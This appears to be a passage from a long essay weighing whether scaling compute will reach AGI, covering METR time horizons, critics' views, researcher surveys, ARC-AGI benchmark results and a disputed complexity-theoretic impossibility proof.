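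METR uses a more intuitive measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers find out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have each model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, not that it can be trusted to work unsupervised for an hour.

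In *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

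METR has nearly run out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not measure reliably above that level. It also described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR's data therefore show very fast progress up to the spring of 2026, but not whether it continued. Epoch AI's index suggests that it did, at about the same pace as in the previous two years.

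Neither measure separates the effect of compute from the effects of other changes. Both also rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, which are the tasks that reinforcement learning can train on. Ord's warning has not been disproved, because in 2026 he was predicting an appreciable slowdown from 2027 on.

### A new outlet or a new method

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides the dispute over scaling into two questions: whether more compute will keep improving AI systems, and whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence. Results since 2024 are mainly relevant to the first question, and people draw opposite conclusions from them.

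Defenders of scaling can say that developers found a new way to use compute. Amodei had always counted reinforcement learning among the objectives that scale, and the networks themselves changed little. "Scaling did not end. It escaped," Rodriguez (2026) writes in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*. He points out that almost every frontier model in 2026 still has a transformer in it, and that the gains come from better data, reinforcement learning, tools, memory and checking.

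A critic can reply that more compute led to further progress only because someone found a new way to train models. OpenAI applied ten times the compute to the old method to make GPT-4.5, but a much cheaper model trained in the new way beat it by 50 points in mathematics.

The critic has the stronger case against the strict claim as it stood in early 2024. "Today's methods" then meant pretraining and some training on human preferences, and more compute did not produce the largest gains. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a fair test so far, and the result was poor, but it doesn't refute the claim because nobody has tried a thousand times more pretraining. A defender can restate the claim to include reinforcement learning, but that is a new claim, and Ord's figures are the main evidence against it. If the defender updates the list of methods every time an old one stalls, the strict claim becomes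 the broad one.

The broad claim is easier to defend if training models to reason was an ordinary improvement, meaning a cheaper way to get results that the old method could also have reached. Ord's exchange rates allow a rough check. If 1,000 times the inference is worth 100 times the pretraining, then 30 times the inference is worth about 10 times the pretraining. On this estimate, o1's longer answers gave OpenAI roughly what another increase in pretraining as large as GPT-4.5's would have given, for far less money up front, which looks like an ordinary improvement. But the estimate leaves out whatever reinforcement learning added beyond longer answers, and o1's gain in mathematics was clearly bigger than the gain from tenfold pretraining had been.

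The record since 2024 supports the broad claim on the first question. On the second, whether this leads to AGI, critics mostly point to what the models still lack.

### What the critics think is missing

Sutskever explained his "age of research" to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. In his view, reinforcement learning makes models like the first student because developers pick training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would explain how a model can get excellent scores and still make foolish mistakes at work. Sutskever has not publicly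 described a worked-out replacement, and he runs a company whose purpose is to find one.

Yann LeCun is more specific. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he names three limits of language models:

- They predict every detail of their input. This works for text, because a model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. It fails for video. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰¹⁰, and most of the detail is unpredictable anyway. LeCun wants systems that first learn a simplified description of a scene and then make predictions about that.
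- They lack a world model, by which he means the ability to predict what state the world will be in after a given action. With one, a system could plan for a situation it had never met.
- They depend on training for the questions people ask, and there is always a "long tail" of questions that nobody prepared them for.

The first limit matters a lot for robots but much less for AGI defined only by non-physical work. On the second, the evidence that Transformer describes is mixed. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it, although it had never been shown a board. Others trained transformers on New York driving routes until the models gave nearly perfect directions, but found that their internal map contained many impossible streets.

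LeCun also says that a pure language model does no search, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and choose among them are no longer pure language models. By this definition, the success of reasoning models doesn't count against his prediction that scaling language models won't reach human-level AI. But the definition also weakens the prediction, which could come true even if successors to o1 reach human-level AI. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and the company he founded to build world models has raised over $1 billion.

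Gary Marcus thinks the missing part is symbolic reasoning, which uses the explicit rules and variables of older AI, and that it should be combined with neural networks. In 2025 he argued that the results of o3 and Grok 4 had proved him right, because both models did better when they could write and run ordinary programs. He has a point, since a program is a set of explicit rules. But developers gave a language model the ability to run programs as a tool, and the model learned when to use it, so a defender of the broad claim can fairly call it one more improvement.

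In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year without human help, whatever developers add to them. People can do this with a brain whose design fits in a small genome. Byrnes takes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. He guesses that once somebody discovers it, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

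If Byrnes is right, the world already has far more compute than AGI requires, and both the strict and the broad claims fail because an idea is missing. He admits that such a profitable discovery rarely goes unnoticed for years, though he mentions wheels on suitcases as one that did. He also states his belief about language models without defending it in that essay. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists, but that doesn't rule out language models matching its abilities less efficiently.

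### How long a new paradigm would take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common conclusion from arguments like these that AGI must be far away. Suppose AGI needs an invention as important as the transformer, which appeared nine years earlier, in 2017. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the next such invention should come in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. If AGI needs something as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five.

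These numbers follow from a formula. If the current paradigm is *a* years old, the chance that it survives for at least *t* more years is a/(a + t). For the transformer, 9/(9 + 3) is 75%, so the chance that it is replaced within three years is 25%. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years, since 9/(9 + 27) is 25%. For deep learning, the corresponding wait is 48 years. Alexander uses the early half of the distribution because he is answering people who dismiss the risk, and it is enough for that purpose, but it does not show that AGI is near. The rule also estimates the wait for only the next big invention, and AGI might need two.

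Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than Lindy's law suggests because the number of researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems are starting to help them. He adds that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mainly because developers had to scale up. A laboratory that found a better method today could immediately give it enormous amounts of compute.

His other argument is that laboratories have little reason to look for a new paradigm while the old one still produces gains. When the gains stop, he argues, they will try proposals that already exist, and progress will resume from where it left off. The events of 2024 fit this well, since OpenAI had released o1-preview before the disappointing news about Orion came out. But that is one episode, and reasoning models were a small change compared with what LeCun or Byrnes has in mind. In Alexander's scenario, compute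 is not enough on either the strict or the broad claim, but AGI could still arrive around 2030. Byrnes, who does not expect AGI from language models, guesses it is 5 to 25 years away.

The companies are hedging too. Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

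### Asking the researchers

The survey sceptics quote most often is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies. About 20% were students. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) presented this as a majority of academics backing LeCun.

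The result is weaker than it looks. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other "embodied" AI. If AGI attracted a similar share, the figure means 76% of between 150 and 260 people who were interested enough to reply. "Scaling up current approaches" is also close to the strict claim, so a researcher who expected AGI from scaling plus a few years of ordinary improvements could have answered "unlikely". And AAAI published the report in March 2025, only six months after the first reasoning models came out.

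In the same survey, 62% of those who answered a question about symbolic techniques said these would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. According to The Decoder, the report's panel of 24 senior researchers listed long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the weaknesses of current systems. Continual learning remains a problem, but METR's results suggest that planning has improved a good deal since the report.

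Opinion was more divided in a newer survey by Cybernews, an online publication, which questioned 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample was small and the question was different, so the result doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2025.

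Of the same 103 people, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These add up to 66%, so at least 18% must believe both that AGI exists or will within five years and that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Those researchers have evidently reached Alexander's conclusion. But more people said AGI existed than said current methods were enough to build it, so a few either contradicted themselves or had a different idea of AGI in mind for each question.

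The wording of a question can change expert forecasts by decades. In late 2023, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the dates should have been close because an occupation is a collection of tasks.

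Researchers' beliefs also vary with their goals. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that most respondents did not aim to create intelligent systems, and that those who did were more likely to call present and future language models intelligent. People who work on these systems may see more of what they can do, or people who believe in them may choose that work. Both sides also have financial incentives, since company leaders need investors to believe in scaling, while the founders of rival start-ups need investors to doubt it.

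Fisher and Severini argue that even the best technical knowledge of today's AI supports few certain conclusions about an AGI nobody has built. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who attributed his worry about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed". Researchers' opinions deserve more weight on narrower questions, such as whether a training method's gains are running out. The AAAI majority was probably right that the methods of 2024 would not reach AGI through compute alone, though nobody asked them about the broad claim.

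## ARC-AGI: a test designed to resist scaling

A test might settle whether compute is enough if developers could not raise their scores just by training larger models on more data. François Chollet proposed such a test in 2019. It is now in its third version, and AI systems have gone from near zero to a high score on each version.

### Skill that developers can buy

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) pointed out that we can't infer the same about a machine that plays well. Its programmers may have built in the knowledge, or it may have practised far more than any person could.

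He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent.

Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored situation. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five had beaten top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100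 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took players who were not champions only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet's definition of intelligence penalises experience and built-in knowledge, but not computation itself. He mentioned efficiency in compute, time and energy only as possible additions. A system that reasoned for days about three examples could therefore count as highly intelligent, while one that had practised on a million similar examples would not.

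### From coloured grids to games

The test that Chollet published with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several small shapes, some repeated, and the second contains only the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to count its shapes, regardless of their position, and draw the most common one. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

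The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world and assume only what Chollet believed people know innately about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept some puzzles private, and most were handmade, so that developers could not easily produce unlimited practice material.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on each one, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, to run competitions based on the test. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and how to win.

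| Version | Human result | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | At least one of three people solved each puzzle | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved each puzzle | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% and 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

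ARC Prize often says that humans score 100%, which means only that at least one person could solve each task. OpenAI estimates that the average person who tested ARC-AGI-3's public games would have scored 48%.

### Ten thousand times the compute

ARC-AGI-1 provides some of the best evidence against the strict claim. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. Over roughly that period, scores rose only from 0% to 5%, even though developers were also improving their data and methods.

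In 2020, by contrast, a competition entry had scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet's explanation is that a language model stores millions of small procedures learned from text and retrieves whichever fits the prompt, but fails when a puzzle requires combining several procedures into a new one.

OpenAI's o3 did much better because it reasoned at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two amounts of inference compute. With 6 attempts at each puzzle, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% for about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% for about $4,560 a puzzle. A person would have charged about $5 a puzzle. The 172-fold increase in compute eliminated roughly half of the remaining errors, but o3 had already achieved most of its improvement over GPT-4o at the lower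 setting.

Chollet concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". This is probably right about pretraining, but a model that failed when it answered directly could do fairly well with far more inference compute. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. He got about 50% of the public puzzles right, although he had to design the search himself. The broad claim requires the change to reasoning models to be an ordinary improvement, and Greenblatt's result makes it look more like one than the jump from 5% to 75.7% does.

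### Practice on similar puzzles

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet's rules allowed that, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without the puzzles, so it could not say how much they had helped.

Other results suggest that practice can help a great deal. ARC Prize gave an award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. After training on ARC-style puzzles, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the winning entry in the 2025 competition, a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Its team generated additional training puzzles and trained the model further on each test puzzle's examples before it answered.

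By the end of 2024, a large collection of low-compute competition programs could together score 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. Nobody would call that collection generally intelligent, so its score supports the worry, described by Aguilera Briones, that the test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. Chollet admitted in 2019 that overlap between puzzles might allow such shortcuts, and that he had not shown that a high score predicts anything outside the test.

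The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles also contributed to the leading models' scores on the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and then train on its successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions would cover most of the puzzles a test could contain. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

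This shows that Gemini had learned from ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles had been online for years. It doesn't show how much of the score came from practice. If most of the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% came from practice, developers had used compute to increase skill in the way Chollet hoped to prevent.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones. It also scores how quickly a player learns. For each level, the score is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI used, then squared. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%. If the AI needed 100, it gets 1%. Reasoning between actions doesn't count as an action, in keeping with Chollet's original definition.

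GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its move and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

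ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra in two setups on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. With an adapter that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9% for $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

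With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", far higher than its score at maximum effort without the adapter. Its score depended more on what it could remember than on how long it reasoned.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. But 99.9% is arguably the better figure for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

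Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a complaint that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The complaint doesn't fit the adapter well, because the adapter consists of general features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products. It fits software designed for particular games better. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

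The adapter cannot explain the rise from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September, which came mostly from better models, though not necessarily from more compute. It is also uncertain which ability improved. Models receive each screen as a grid of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perceiving the screen affects scores more than planning does. The foundation had rejected this explanation because Claude could win at least one game with the right software.

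### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and says it is meaningful progress towards generalization. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions used even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

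It does not claim that Astra is AGI, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around the time of this model. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, so they cover very little of what people can learn.

When ARC Prize launched the games, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The gap is closing by that standard, since models took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. For its next test, ARC Prize is considering recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people can't do those things, so a machine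 that failed such a test might still meet Chollet's standard.

### Sixty thousand years of StarCraft

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a wider objection to scaling that is also based on efficiency. It argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data and that more compute won't provide this ability. Its main example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then, according to the essay, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

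For comparison, the essay imagines a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of play. Even this person would have learned more than 2,500 times faster. The exact ratio depends on whether one counts the play of all the agents or of only one. DeepMind said in January 2019 that each agent in an earlier version had played for up to 200 years, so the 60,000 years presumably add together many agents that trained side by side. But 200 years is still far more practice than any human player has had.

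The essay then argues that developers can't make up for slow learning with more data, because hardly any exists for many skills. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and companies negotiate in private. Conditions also change. Some leading StarCraft players thought AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the few people at its level played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar did not learn from them.

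### Slow training and quick learning

Defenders of scaling can reply that a system may learn very slowly in training and still learn quickly in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, argued for this. In one of its examples, GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented word and used the word correctly in a new sentence, without any change to its parameters. On this view, training resembles evolution more than childhood. Slow training doesn't make a system a slow learner, any more than the hundreds of millions of years that brains took to evolve make a child one.

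AlphaStar's 60,000 years are evidence about learning during training, while ARC-AGI-3 tests learning during use. In 2020, the reply would have failed on ARC's puzzles, because GPT-3 solved none of them, though it could learn a new word from one example. Astra's result strongly supports the reply. On games it had presumably never seen, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. This counts particularly against the essay, because its author had written in a comment that almost all benchmarks were meaningless as evidence of progress towards AGI, except perhaps ARC-AGI. The essay also said that no language model had produced a correct and new idea in any academic field, which is no longer true, since AI has solved open Erdős problems.

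Whether Astra is *intelligent* by Chollet's definition depends on what counts as experience. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how well models reuse the rules they infer, counts only the examples within a puzzle, not earlier training. If we count experience the same way in the games, Astra learns them more efficiently than people do. But Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use his kind of test to compare people with systems that have much more prior knowledge, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has far more than a newborn. This question doesn't matter to anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do.

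The objection is still strong for skills that take longer to learn. A game in ARC-AGI-3 responds immediately to every action, and its rules stay the same. A therapist may wait months to find out whether an approach has helped, and a StarCraft player faces opponents who are learning too. Astra also keeps what it learns during a game only in its notes and conversation history, and its parameters do not change. To test the reply properly, researchers would have to give a model and a group of people the same unfamiliar job for several months and compare how much each improved.

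## The proposed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

Most of the objections so far leave open whether a big enough training run would work. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved mathematically that no feasible training run can. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the mind is a kind of computation. But they argue that learning human-level behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for anyone ever to carry it out. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

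If the proof is correct, the strict and broad claims are both false, because the proof is meant to cover every learning method, including those not yet invented. The limit claim could still be true, since unlimited compute is enough for any finite amount of computation.

### Costs that double

A lock with a row of on-off switches might open for only one combination. If the only way to find it is to try them all, each extra switch doubles the work. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second needs about a second for 30 switches, 37 years for 60, and 39 billion years for 90, which is nearly three times the age of the universe.

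Faster machines hardly help. Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be enough to try every combination of 88 on/off switches if each try took one FLOP. Compute for the largest training run is growing fivefold a year, which would add only about two switches each year.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the steps grow as the cube of the size, tripling the input multiplies the work by 27, which is slow but possible. By contrast, trying every combination of on/off switches takes about 10¹⁸ times as many steps for 90 switches as for 30.

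Van Rooij and colleagues' proof concerns a type of problem called NP-hard. Many problems, such as giant sudokus, have solutions that are quick to check but seem slow to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these, so a fast method for it would solve every one of them quickly. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the proof depends on an assumption of this kind.

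### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no larger than some given size, that responds to new situations as people do. The standard is deliberately low:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

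- A(s) is the program's response to a new situation s, which n bits describe.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance that a random guess is human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

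If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. The learning method also doesn't have to find such a program reliably, since one success in 10,000 attempts could be enough.

Dr. Ingenia has other advantages over real developers. The data contain no errors or bias, any learning method is allowed, and a suitable program certainly exists, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from a computation. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be intractable for real developers too.

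### The reduction

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly could also quickly solve another problem already known to be hard.

That other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either a small, fast program can predict the single bit perfectly from the string, or no program of that size can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no tractable method can always tell the two cases apart.

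Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Give the method the examples, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a person's behaviour.
2. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on new examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

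If a perfect program exists, running the method enough times will almost certainly find one that beats chance. For example, if each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 50,000 runs have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If no program can beat chance, the method can't find one. The procedure takes a tractable number of steps, so it would solve a problem that no tractable method can solve. The fast learning method therefore can't exist.

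This proves that no single fast method can learn to beat chance from *every* source of examples that a small, fast program could predict. It proves something about people only if the first step holds, and that step treats arbitrary strings as if they were human behaviour.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. The same steps would prove that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. They would also prove that nobody can train a program to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a beginner could do in minutes.

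Guerzhoy traces the mistake to a change in where the examples come from. In the main text they come from people, but in the appendix the learning method has to work "regardless of the distribution", so it must handle examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. One such source is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to predict the output without running it. A method that learned human behaviour very well might still fail on hash functions, and that failure would have no bearing on whether human behaviour can be learned. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves.

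Dr. Ingenia has better data than real developers, but needs a method that can learn from every possible source, which they don't. Dr. Ingenia's problem is therefore not simply an easier version of theirs.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to assuming that every logical formula is difficult because SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true, is NP-hard, when there is a fast method for all formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables each. Chess is another example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess generalized to boards of any size takes exponential time, yet programs beat every human player on the ordinary board.

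A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results are mainly about "deterministic, fully general solutions". This is only partly right about van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which also covers methods that use random numbers and produce answers barely better than guessing. The theorem applies only to fully general methods, though, so it can't exclude one that works on human behaviour in particular.

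Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a response. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still treat the result as established, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk van Rooij gave that year, has a more careful version, in which the problem is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A well-chosen type of model might therefore make learning easier, but this version still doesn't address the difference between human behaviour and arbitrary data.

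### Repairing the proof

A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy considers the reply that human behaviour is so varied as to be almost arbitrary. He says a proof of this would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't give one.

Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one of the 64 rounds of the hash function SHA-256 by hand in about 17 minutes. Human behaviour therefore includes at least some computation of hash functions, and nobody could learn to predict the results from inputs and outputs alone. But a learner that also saw Shirriff's working, or the published code for SHA-256, would have a much easier task. A machine also doesn't need to predict the results without doing the calculation to be human-level,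 because another person couldn't do that either.

The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit its data equally well. No learner beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a learner with a suitable bias can do far better on a particular problem. The knowledge about objects that Rodney Brooks noticed in image-recognition networks is one such bias. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good enough bias for AGI, but there is no proof of that either.

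The proof faces a deeper difficulty because the paper assumes that a program for human behaviour exists. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem at once. We can't use such a method because nobody knows the program, but in complexity theory a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists. A hardness proof therefore has to define a large family of possible patterns of human behaviour, rather than one fixed pattern, and show that no single method could learn them all. Even then, developers might need to learn only the pattern that people actually have.

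### Testing the theorem on existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing AI. They write that today's systems do not meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, and that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations".

Language models meet that standard for at least one kind of human behaviour, writing. Chinchilla chose from about 32,000 tokens, so a random guess at the next one would be right about 0.003% of the time. It gave the right token a typical probability of 14.4%, more than 4,000 times higher. Writing is only part of human behaviour, and the theorem is about what happens as situations become longer and more complex without limit. But that also means the theorem doesn't show how complex a situation must be before learning becomes intractable, and the situations people face might all fall below that point.

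The paper predicts that careful tests will keep exposing differences between AI systems and people. This has often been true, as when a model solves a hard mathematics problem and then makes a mistake no person would make. But such differences are weak evidence for the theorem, because a system that learned from text and had no body would probably behave differently from people even if human behaviour were easy to learn.

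### Children and evolution

Children learn human behaviour mostly from other people, and within a few years they far exceed Dr. Ingenia's low standard. If the mind is a computation, as the paper assumes, a child's brain must learn human behaviour by a method that needs only a feasible amount of computation. A child also has innate brain structure and can try things out as well as watch. But the paper lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, so it should allow one with the same innate structure. Children are therefore good reason to think that such a method exists, though not that engineers can find it.

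Evolution produced human-level intelligence by keeping small improvements and building on them, as training does when it gradually adjusts a network's parameters. Trying genomes at random would have covered far too few of them. Even if each of the 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's evolution anchor had tested a different genome, they would have covered every combination of only about 136 bits, and the human genome contains about 6 billion. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to how hard a search is, though this doesn't show that training will also find human-level intelligence.

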